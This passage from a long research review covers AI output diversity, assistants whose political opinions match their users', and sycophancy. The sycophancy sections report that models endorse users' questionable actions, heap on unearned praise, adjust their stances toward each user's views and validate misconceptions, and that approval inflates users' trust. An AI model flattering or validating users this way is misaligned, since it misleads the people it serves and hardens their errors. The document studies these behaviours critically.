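These values of α and β are invented. We can't use the estimate of 0.57 directly in the formula, because the researchers fitted it to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. So we can derive the direction of the effect, but we can't work out its size in a real assistant from this experiment.

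In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories and found that the models kept reusing names such as Elara and Elias. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average.

But raters' preferences may not be the main cause of this narrowing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two small model families through each stage of training. By the final stage, the surprise per token of their stories, as measured by an outside model, had fallen by about 8% in one family and 24% in the other. Almost all of this drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they had trained on any preferences. Narrowing also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*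 (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be more varied than the human texts they are meant to resemble.

Models can still give unusual answers after training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that asking a model for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. People who compared pairs of outputs confirmed that the writing was more varied, but the researchers didn't ask them which outputs they preferred.

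### Do models vary less than people?

It matters that models converge on one answer mainly because people have different tastes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested both how much models vary and how much people disagree. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to each of 25 models, 50 times per request, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same Chinese developer produced the same self-help motto word for word.

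The researchers also had 25 people judge each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers, for 31,250 judgements in all. People often split over which answer was better. Reward models' scores tracked average human ratings less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that decline is unavoidable, since any scorer has trouble ranking nearly equal answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a claim about narrowness needs a baseline. The only one Jiang and colleagues gave was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, which any writer who stays on topic will exceed. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the similarity of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they sorted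 the ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

Nobody collected human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. People have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. If four-fifths of people would also mention a river, the models' answers are no narrower than their users'.

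*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), from Meta's Community Alignment project, compares people and models on the same scale. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers were selected to differ in values, with one balanced and one at each extreme. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

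The main analysis used two dimensions from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, a traditional answer might mention the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. The researchers scored each person by the answers they chose, then scored 21 models by the answers they wrote.

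People in every country were spread across all four combinations of values, but the models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people had scores in the range that the models covered. The other 59% may still like what assistants tell them. The main analysis excludes every case in which someone picked the default Llama answer, so it can't show how often people are content with the default. Human scores also clustered around the middle, which fits the high approval of balanced answers in PARETO, although someone who alternates between the extremes would also score there.

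The study also doesn't show that people like unusual answers because they are unusual. A religious answer is distinctive compared with what models usually write, but it may be what a religious person's friends would say. A religious user who picks it belongs in the bottom-left cell of the table, where the answer is distinctive and agrees with the user.

The study exposes a weakness in the evidence for typicality bias, because raters can only choose from the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. On average, a set of four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this method to collect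 233,319 comparisons, from which a model can learn preferences that ordinary datasets miss.

### Everyone's second choice

The typical answer can get the highest average rating even if most people would choose something else. Suppose 100 users rate five answers, one typical and four unusual. The typical answer is the favourite of 28 users, and each unusual answer is the favourite of 18. Everyone gives their favourite a 7. Those who favour an unusual answer give the typical one a 6, and all other ratings are 4.

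The typical answer then averages 6.3 and each unusual answer 4.5. Head-to-head, the typical answer beats any unusual one by 82 votes to 18. Either result would lead a company to conclude that its users want the typical answer, and a model trained on a single score per answer would learn to give it. Yet if users could see all five answers, 72 of the 100 would pick one of the four unusual answers, with 18 choosing each.

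The numbers are made up, and the example works only because the typical answer is nearly everyone's second choice. But real averages also hide such differences. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had polished. On average they preferred the polished versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but they preferred the human original for a substantial share of the texts, and individual tastes differed notably.

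This also explains how typicality bias and the Community Alignment results can both be real. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated what raters prefer on average when they compare two answers, while Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked what each person picks from a wider range of answers.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have asked users to choose between an assistant with distinctive views and a conventional one. The closest is a small study of writing, *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), in which Khan and Wester built a system that samples a model 12 times to find its usual answer to a request, then steers new text away from that answer. Sixteen people, 15 of whom used AI daily or weekly, compared the system's output with ordinary output on three tasks: rewriting a science fiction premise, explaining a topic and brainstorming.

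Eleven of the 16 participants were willing to use the strongly steered version for at least two of the tasks, compared with three for the ordinary version. They also rated it more useful (3.6 against 3.1 out of 5) and more coherent. The study is weak evidence that people are tired of typical answers, though. Each version produced only one text per task, so a few lucky outputs could account for the result. The overall differences among the four versions tested, both in willingness to use them and in how original people found them, were not statistically significant. At the end, half the participants included the strongly steered version among the systems they most wanted and only one included the ordinary version, but by then the researchers had explained the problem of AI sameness to them. The results also may not apply to unusual opinions, because a reader can enjoy an unusual science fiction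 premise without having to decide whether it is true.

A better experiment would fill all four cells of the table. Participants would first give their own views on perhaps 40 questions without settled answers, about work, family, money and taste. The researchers would put the same questions to many models and sort the answers by position rather than by similarity score, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity scores are a poor guide to whether two answers share an idea. Each participant would then discuss some questions on which they hold the typical view and some on which they don't. Otherwise, everyone who agreed with the distinctive assistant would have unusual opinions, and people with unusual opinions may differ from everyone else in other ways.

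The assistants would run on the same model and write at the same length. Their views would stay fixed whatever the user thought, so a distinctive assistant could not win users over through sycophancy. Independent raters would check that the arguments were equally clear and well made. Nik Khah and Bahreini note that text a model generates to be improbable is often bad, so without this check we could not tell whether people rejected a view because it was unusual or because it was badly argued.

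Participants would talk with both kinds of assistant, choose one or neither for their next conversation, and then have access to both for a month. If people like distinctiveness itself, they should choose the distinctive assistant even when both assistants agree with them or both disagree. If they only want agreement, that preference should disappear in those comparisons. Detecting a 55–45 split with 80% power would take about 780 people per comparison, a large sample but smaller than those in several of the studies above.

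The experiment would also need several distinctive assistants with different views. With only one, a loss could mean that people dislike unusual views in general or just those particular views. If each distinctive assistant lost to the conventional one in a head-to-head choice, but most people picked a distinctive one from the full set, then the typical answer would be a good second choice, as in the invented example.

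## Assistants that share the user's opinion

Liberals and conservatives could come to use different AI assistants, much as they watch different partisan news channels. For this to happen and to matter, people would have to rate an assistant more highly when it shares their opinions, choose such an assistant when they have the option, and believe different things as a result. There is good evidence that people give these assistants higher ratings, weaker evidence that they choose them, and mixed evidence that using them changes beliefs. Nobody may need to switch assistants, though, because a single assistant can adjust its opinions to match each user's.

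### Similarity-attraction

Psychologists have long found that people tend to like others who share their attitudes, values and traits. They call this *similarity-attraction*, and one explanation is that like-minded people make us feel understood and confirm that our views are sound. In 2000, Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee found that people also preferred computers whose personality resembled their own. Eder and colleagues tested whether similarity in opinions and personality also attracts people to modern assistants.

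The 1,000 participants, a representative British sample, each answered four questions about one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, taxes on the rich, animal research, or limits on hate speech. They then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 that argued for one side, and rated the assistant on 5-point scales. They learned only afterwards that the researchers had assigned the assistant a side.

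Sharing the user's opinion raised every rating of the assistant. We used the paper's reported slopes to calculate the gap for people whose opinion was one point from neutral on a scale from −2 to +2. Averaged over supporters and critics, they trusted a matching assistant 0.53 points more than an opposing one, found it 0.43 points more competent, and were 0.36 points more satisfied with it. The gap in trust is about half a standard deviation, so a random person with a matching assistant would report more trust than a random person with an opposing one about 64% of the time. The gap was wider for people with stronger opinions.

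This experiment had no balanced assistant for comparison, but judging by PARETO, annoyance at being contradicted may account for most of the gap. The conversations also differed in more than opinion. In the paper's sample transcripts, the matching assistant enthusiastically agrees with nearly every message, while the opposing one keeps raising objections, so people may simply have preferred a pleasant chat to an argument.

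*How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments with 513 people in total. Participants accepted and relied on AI more when they thought the slant of its text or images matched their own politics. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their smartphones, which is surprising because an assistant's view on taxes has no bearing on whether it will handle private data safely. However, the comparison is based on the match people perceived, and some may have perceived a match because they already liked the system.

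### Introverts and the introverted assistant

Matching the assistant's personality to the user's did not have the same effect. Eder and colleagues measured how extroverted each participant was and randomly gave them an extroverted or an introverted assistant. Introverts and extroverts gave the extroverted assistant similar ratings. Introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extroverts did on trust, competence, warmth and satisfaction, the reverse of what similarity-attraction predicts.

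Opinion match had a small effect on trust (0.22 on a standardised scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship) and on competence (0.19). The effects of personality match were −0.07 on trust and −0.06 on competence.

Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts prefer a partner who keeps the conversation going, which an introverted assistant doesn't do. They also suggest that people have become used to outgoing assistants. The instructions may also have changed more than extroversion. When the researchers gave the assistants a personality questionnaire, the extroverted version also scored as more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded. Introverts may therefore have disliked some other quality of the introverted assistant. The researchers didn't check whether participants saw it as introverted.

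### Perceived and measured persuasion

Participants rated matching assistants as more persuasive, by 0.52 points for someone one point from neutral. But when they answered the four opinion questions again, those who had talked to an opposing assistant had moved further towards its side. The paper's regression gives these average shifts, in points towards the assistant's position:

| Participant's opinion | Opposing assistant | Matching assistant |
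|---|---|---|
| Supporter (+1) | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Critic (−1) | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Eder and colleagues think AI may be unusually persuasive when it disagrees with people. They considered whether people whose assistants shared their opinion were already at the end of the scale and could not move further, but only 3% of participants had started there.

*Regression to the mean* could also explain the pattern. Someone who scores +1 on a questionnaire may have done so partly by chance, for example by misreading a question, and chance is unlikely to push their second score as far in the same direction. High scores therefore tend to fall and low scores tend to rise, even if nobody changes their mind. This drift makes assistants that oppose the user's opinion look more persuasive than they are, and assistants that share it look less persuasive.

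Suppose both kinds of assistant moved everyone 0.20 points towards the assistant's side, and people one point from neutral also drifted 0.15 points towards the middle. The total shift towards the assistant's side would be 0.35 with an opposing assistant (0.20 + 0.15) and 0.05 with a matching one (0.20 − 0.15). These are the averages of the two columns in the table. A drift of that size would not be unusual for a four-question scale.

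The data can't show which explanation is right, because a real advantage for opposing assistants would produce the same numbers. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed a control group that answered the questions twice without talking to an assistant. But under either explanation, matching assistants were no better than opposing ones at changing minds. When people call an assistant persuasive, they may largely mean that they agree with it.

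### Choosing a left or right chatbot

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 293 Americans choose one of two chatbots and use it to check eight political headlines. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right.

Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Moderates mostly went left too, at 75.4%.

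The menu listed example sources for each bot but didn't call either one liberal or conservative. One bot's sources were The Guardian, The Huffington Post, MSNBC, The Daily Beast and Mother Jones, and the other's were The American Conservative, Breitbart, Fox News, The Daily Caller and Newsmax. Participants chose between these lists before seeing an answer from either bot, and they may have had reasons other than politics.

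Politics may have influenced conservatives' choices more than liberals', even though a smaller share of conservatives chose their own side's bot. Three-quarters of moderates, who had no side to match, chose the bot with the left-leaning list of outlets, perhaps because they knew those outlets better or thought them more accurate. Compared with moderates, liberals were 13 percentage points more likely to choose that bot, and conservatives were 40 points less likely.

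The study also didn't offer a balanced bot. Balanced answers do well in ratings, so such a bot might have drawn many users from both sides, which would have made the same people look much less partisan.

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from the social network X, where users can tag an AI account under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, made from February to September 2025 to two bots, Perplexity and Grok, the latter made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Fact-check?* (2026), a later study of such requests, summarises the earlier paper's finding that people who asked Grok leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic.

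Both bots were available on the same site, so this is closer to a real choice than picking an option in a survey. But the records don't show why people chose each bot. Musk's politics are well known, and someone may pick Grok out of loyalty to him without knowing how it answers. *Fact-check?* points out that some users tag a bot only to mock the person who wrote the post.

A company's reputation can be a poor guide to its assistant's opinions. Stanford's business school reports that in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, both Democrats and Republicans saw the answers of xAI's models as the second most left-leaning of any company's. Republicans who chose xAI's Grok in 2025 for its politics may not have got an assistant that shared their opinions.

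### Fact-checks from the other side

If people believed only the assistants that shared their politics, choosing assistants by politics would lead each side to believe different things. He and colleagues tested whether people do this in another experiment, in which 412 Americans used each bot for four headlines. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after talking to a bot. The table shows the average change in trust in this experiment and in the one where people chose their bot.

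| Headline and verdict | Used both bots | Chose a bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed bots' verdicts on headlines nearly as much when the bot had opposing politics as when it shared their own. For false headlines, shared politics made no difference. Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot shared the participant's politics, but the effect was negligible. The effect was a little larger when the headline was good news for the other party. In those cases, a bot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than one that seemed moderately close.

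So the choice of bot affects beliefs mainly when the bots give different verdicts. These two seldom disagreed, because the researchers told both to consult professional fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. The left-leaning bot labelled true headlines correctly 88% to 91% of the time, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. Conservatives who chose their own side's bot therefore lost a little accuracy. They could lose much more with a partisan bot that ignored fact-checkers, because a wrong verdict lowered participants' trust in a true headline as much as a correct one raised it.

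*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports that people who talked with a partisan model were more likely to adopt its opinions and make decisions that matched those opinions, even when the model opposed their own party.

But the models in that experiment were deliberately biased, and ordinary assistants may have much less influence. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), American voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position on average. The whole effect came from models that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side, which moved people over 10 points more than models without these instructions. The researchers found no effect from the models without these instructions, and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat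 as meaningful.

The argument about sorting is weakest in its claim that the assistant people choose changes their political opinions. Choosing one ordinary assistant over another may have little effect, at least in one conversation. The risk is greater if a company instructs its assistant to argue for a side. Sorting could also harden the views people already have, which these experiments were not well designed to detect. If regression to the mean explains the results of Eder and colleagues, their matching assistants pushed people about 0.20 points further the way they already leaned.

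### Do assistants already match their users?

All of this assumes that each assistant has fixed opinions and that users have to find one that shares theirs. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether six systems' answers change with the user, using 7,500 scripted conversations about five topics. In each conversation, a fictional user revealed a view through small talk, asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a straight answer. Within each topic, the users differed only in the view they revealed. There were 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and view.

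Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. The table gives each system's average score for the types of user who got the lowest and highest scores, leaving out refusals. Timoneda counts answers that describe the sides without endorsing one as refusals.

| System | Refusals on abortion | Lowest and highest average position |
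|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | few positions taken |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | no positions taken |

GPT's answers shifted towards each user's opinion but didn't always match it. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, but gave strong conservatives a mixture of liberal, neutral and conservative answers that averaged close to the centre. Grok did roughly the opposite, matching conservatives' opinions and giving liberals answers near the centre. Claude rarely took a position, except with strong conservatives, for whom it did so 35% of the time. Some of those positions were liberal and some conservative, so Claude treated these users differently without consistently agreeing with them.

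An assistant's replies can also lean to one side before anyone asks for its opinion. In an additional analysis, Timoneda scored the replies to the user's opening remarks about abortion, giving 5 to a reply that took no side. By the last remark, DeepSeek's replies averaged 6.91 for strong liberals and 2.92 for strong conservatives, and Mistral's averaged 8.26 and 3.65. Both systems then usually refused to answer when asked directly. A user could reasonably conclude that the assistant agreed with them but would not say so.

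How far an assistant moved towards the user's opinion depended as much on the topic as on the company that made it. All six systems moved strongly towards the user's taste when asked about pineapple on pizza, and all six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics almost the same answer as they gave other users. Gemma avoided taking a position with sceptics about half the time, but kept to the scientific consensus when it did answer. Grok's average fell from 9.64 with a user who had revealed nothing to 6.78 with a strong sceptic, and roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright.

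The abortion averages for the systems that usually refused to answer come from a minority of conversations, and the users who got an answer may not be typical. The evidence for GPT's shift is stronger, and the shift remained even when every refusal was scored in the way least favourable to the finding. The users were scripts, so the study can't show whether real people would notice or like the match.

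An assistant's opinions can also change with a new version. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study. When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals by the last time it was pressed for an answer. Grok 4.3 averaged 3.9 for the same users at that point, but it still agreed with conservatives. A liberal who had chosen Grok 3 because it shared their views would have found that the new version no longer did.

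Assistants can carry what they learn about a user from one subject to another. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT typically Republican or Democratic statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other topics. The answers followed the politics the statements implied, and one set of recommendations included going to church. Timoneda found less of this. When the scripted user asked about gun control after the conversation about abortion, only Grok's answers followed the user's position on abortion.

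### Drifting towards the user

Even an assistant told to disagree with the user may not keep disagreeing. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues, including researchers at the University of Washington, had 266 Americans each consider one of 50 controversial topics. Two groups spent at least 10 minutes debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against them. For one of these groups, the model also received personal information, including each participant's age, education, one-sentence self-description and written argument on the topic. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web.

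After the debate, the researchers had the model rate its position on the topic. On a 5-point scale, it had moved by an average of 1.19 points in the standard group and 1.48 in the personalised group. The participants moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points, little more than the 0.75 in the control group, and the differences could easily be due to chance. In the standard group, the average distance between person and model shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71, mostly because the model moved. It usually ended up near neutral rather than on the participant's side.

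Jiang, Guo and colleagues interpret this as over-alignment, but the model may have been returning to its usual behaviour. GPT-4o began the debate with an extreme position it would not normally take. If the influence of its instructions faded as the conversation went on, it would have drifted back towards a balanced answer, which would also have brought it closer to the user's opinion. The researchers could have tested this by having the model debate someone who agreed with it, or who had no opinion, and checking whether it still moved towards the middle.

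The individual messages provide some evidence that the model was responding to the person. When participants appealed to emotion, for example by calling the sale of location data "dystopian", the model shifted its stance in its next reply 40% of the time. Personal stories also shifted its stance. These shifts are stance adaptation but not necessarily sycophancy, since a good argument should sometimes change an assistant's position.

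The researchers also conclude that personal information made the model shift more. The difference between 1.19 and 1.48 points is some evidence for this, but with about 80 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

Compared with the control group, the gap between participants' opinions and the model's in the standard group narrowed by 44% of the length of the scale, but participants perceived it narrowing by only 29%. They also rated the personalised and standard versions as about equally sycophantic, at 4.4 and 4.6 out of 9.

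## How sycophancy changes ratings and trust

In most experiments, people rate an assistant higher and trust it more when it tells them what they want to hear, but a few experiments show that this can reduce trust. The results conflict partly because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours that users react to differently.

### Four ways to please Dana

Suppose Dana tells an assistant that she is resigning because her manager has never respected her. The assistant could be sycophantic in four ways. It could change its advice when she objects (stance adaptation), call her plan brilliant (praise), tell her she is right to put herself first (social sycophancy), or accept her framing of the situation by helping her write the resignation letter without asking what the manager actually did. The last is probably the hardest to notice, because the reply needn't contain any agreement or compliment.

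*ELEPHANT* (2025), a test for language models, treats accepting the user's framing as part of social sycophancy. It uses the sociological concept of *face*, the self-image people want to maintain in front of others. An assistant can protect a user's face by affirming them or by not correcting them when they need it. When people asked for advice, models offered emotional validation 76% of the time on average and accepted the user's framing 90% of the time, both far more often than human advisers did.

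Accepting a framing is often right, though, since most people who say their manager is rude do have a rude manager. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists four dimensions that the test now covers: validation, indirect criticism, accepted framing, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side the user is on. It notes that the first three can be appropriate. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the validation score flags any reply that acknowledges the user's feelings, even if the reply also gives correct and independent advice. By that measure, the warm assistant from Dana's original example would score as more sycophantic than the independent one, although both give the same advice for the same reasons.

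### Hard cases

Sycophancy is easy to identify when an assistant endorses an obvious mistake, but other cases are less clear.

An assistant can give a correct answer and still be sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines genuine agreement as echoing a user's correct claim, and sycophantic agreement as echoing a false one when the model gives the right answer if asked neutrally. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 6, agreeing is genuine. But an assistant that agrees with everything would also agree with this, so to tell whether it is sycophantic, we would have to see how it responds to a user who says 5.

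Genuine and sycophantic agreement differ inside the models. Vennemeyer and colleagues represented genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise each as a direction in the numbers a model computes while processing text. In the early layers of one model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. Praise had its own direction throughout. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each behaviour with little effect on the other two, so training a model to stop endorsing errors may not stop it from flattering people.

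Some tests wrongly count justified agreement as sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes a method in which the user objects to a model's first answer and researchers attribute any change to sycophancy. SycEval, a test of this kind summarised in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), found sycophancy in 58% of interactions. That figure includes "progressive" cases, in which the user was right and the model moved to the correct answer. Most people would call this correcting a mistake. However, simply telling the model it was wrong, without evidence, produced the most progressive cases, and a model that changes its answer without evidence may also give up a correct one.

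An assistant can also look sycophantic because its fixed view happens to match the user's, as the independent assistant's does with Dana's colleague. Researchers can check for this by changing the user's opinion and keeping everything else the same, as Timoneda did with scripted users. ELEPHANT's moral test similarly describes one conflict from each person's point of view. An assistant that tells both people they are in the right can't be applying a fixed standard. This check would miss an assistant whose company gave it a fixed opinion to please the majority of customers who hold it, because that assistant would express the same opinion to everyone.

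Finally, an assistant can praise a user while disagreeing with them. It might tell Dana that her plan is courageous and extremely well thought out, but that she should wait. The advice isn't sycophantic, so the question is whether she has earned the praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure this as

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

W = α / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁(V − E)))

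P is the amount of praise in the reply and W is the amount the situation warrants. V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the quality expected from that person. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to human judgements. Warranted praise rises when people do better than expected, up to a limit of α. Enthusiastic praise for solving a simple sum is therefore fine if the user is five years old but excessive if the user is an engineer.

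By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained excess praise. The rates were much higher when users offered moral reasoning (53.9% and 41.9%), while Claude's rate on chemistry questions was 0.3%. Flattery is thus most common where it is hardest to show that praise is undeserved. People also disagree about how much praise is too much. Two teachers, each with over 30 years of experience, agreed only moderately with each other (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less with the researchers (0.45).

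### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues studied social sycophancy in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They used 11,587 prompts and had a language model judge whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by models | Endorsed by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
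| Conflicts in which Reddit users blamed the poster | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful actions | 6,560 | 47% | not given |

According to the article, models endorsed actions 48% more than humans on the general requests. This seems to mean 48 percentage points, because the article's chart labels it as the difference from the human figure of 39%. Adding the two gives the 87% in the table. The headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans, matches the average of 48, 51 and 47.

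Some of these figures look worse than they are. The human rate for the Reddit conflicts is 0% because the researchers picked only posts where the community had condemned the author. An individual human adviser would surely have sided with some of those authors. The percentages for general advice and harmful actions also leave out most answers, because most neither endorsed nor rejected the action. A typical model took a clear position in 1,432 of its 6,560 answers about harmful actions. It explicitly endorsed the action in 47% of those, or roughly 10% of all its answers.

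That is still a lot of endorsements for actions such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Users may also take an answer that simply helps with a bad plan as approval. In the 2025 preprint, the researchers report that their findings hold when they include implicit approval.

### Approval raises ratings and both kinds of trust

The published article includes three experiments with 2,405 people. The preprint had only two of them, with 1,604 people, and its headline figure for the models was 50%.

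In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had blamed the narrator, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. Half the replies were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. The second experiment, which the preprint lacked, gave 801 people the machine-like replies and told half of them that a human had written the advice. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving model.

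The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on scales of about seven points.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, two tones | Imagined conflict, human or AI adviser | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
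| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Approval raised every rating of the adviser. The rise in moral trust is the most troubling, because participants in the imagined conflicts considered the adviser more honest and ethical when it gave its approval, the verdict that the community had rejected. Approval had a larger effect on how people viewed the conflict. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

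The third experiment is the most realistic but also the hardest to interpret, because nobody established who was at fault in each quarrel. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and approving of good behaviour isn't sycophancy. But the approving model endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do, so the experiment is a fair guide to what happens when people discuss their quarrels with a commercial assistant.

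People who thought a human had written the advice rated it higher than people who thought it came from AI, including by 1.09 points on moral trust. But the advice changed both groups' judgement of the conflict by about the same amount.

### Validation and one-sided facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments about politics rather than personal conflicts, with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One version validated their views on gun control, another questioned them, and a third had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

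People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more than the disagreeable ones and chose them more often. According to Iyer, the sycophantic version made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

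Rathje and colleagues included a control group and found that agreement and disagreement moved people's opinions by similar amounts in opposite directions. This suggests that regression to the mean explains much of why opposing assistants seemed so much more persuasive than matching ones in the study by Eder and colleagues, which had no control group. The results are also evidence that an assistant that shares someone's opinion can harden it, though the change was small, at two or three points on a 100-point scale.

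The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the user's view, while others agreed or disagreed without supplying any. The selection of facts accounted for the change in how extreme people's views were, and validation accounted for their enjoyment. When the chatbots gave no facts, the sycophantic and disagreeable versions did not differ in their effect on extremity. A company could therefore, in principle, keep much of a chatbot's pleasant manner and still have it present the evidence fairly.

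### Do users notice?

Many users don't seem to notice sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. In PARETO, people similarly found one-sided answers fair when the answers took their side.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, the advice had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. People who most want an impartial opinion may therefore be the most influenced by approving advice, if they think it is impartial.

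These participants used only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students two chatbots, one after the other, to help them fix faulty machine-learning programs. One chatbot validated the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The researchers kept the tone similar, so the correcting chatbot might begin a correction with "Great idea". Students did worse with the validating chatbot, yet they rated both equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. The study was small, and its participants were novices, who are least able to spot a wrong answer.

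Other users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed posts and comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Some users recognised sycophancy from stock compliments at the start of a reply. Others tested the assistant with a business idea they knew was bad, put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or noticed that the answer changed with the wording of the question. The study can't show how many users detect sycophancy, because the researchers searched for posts with words related to it, and people who never notice it have no reason to write about it.

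Compliments seem easier to notice than agreement. Anyone can see that a reply opens with "Beautiful question", but to tell that an answer has been slanted to agree with them, users need to know the subject or have a second answer to compare.

### Agreement with and without compliments

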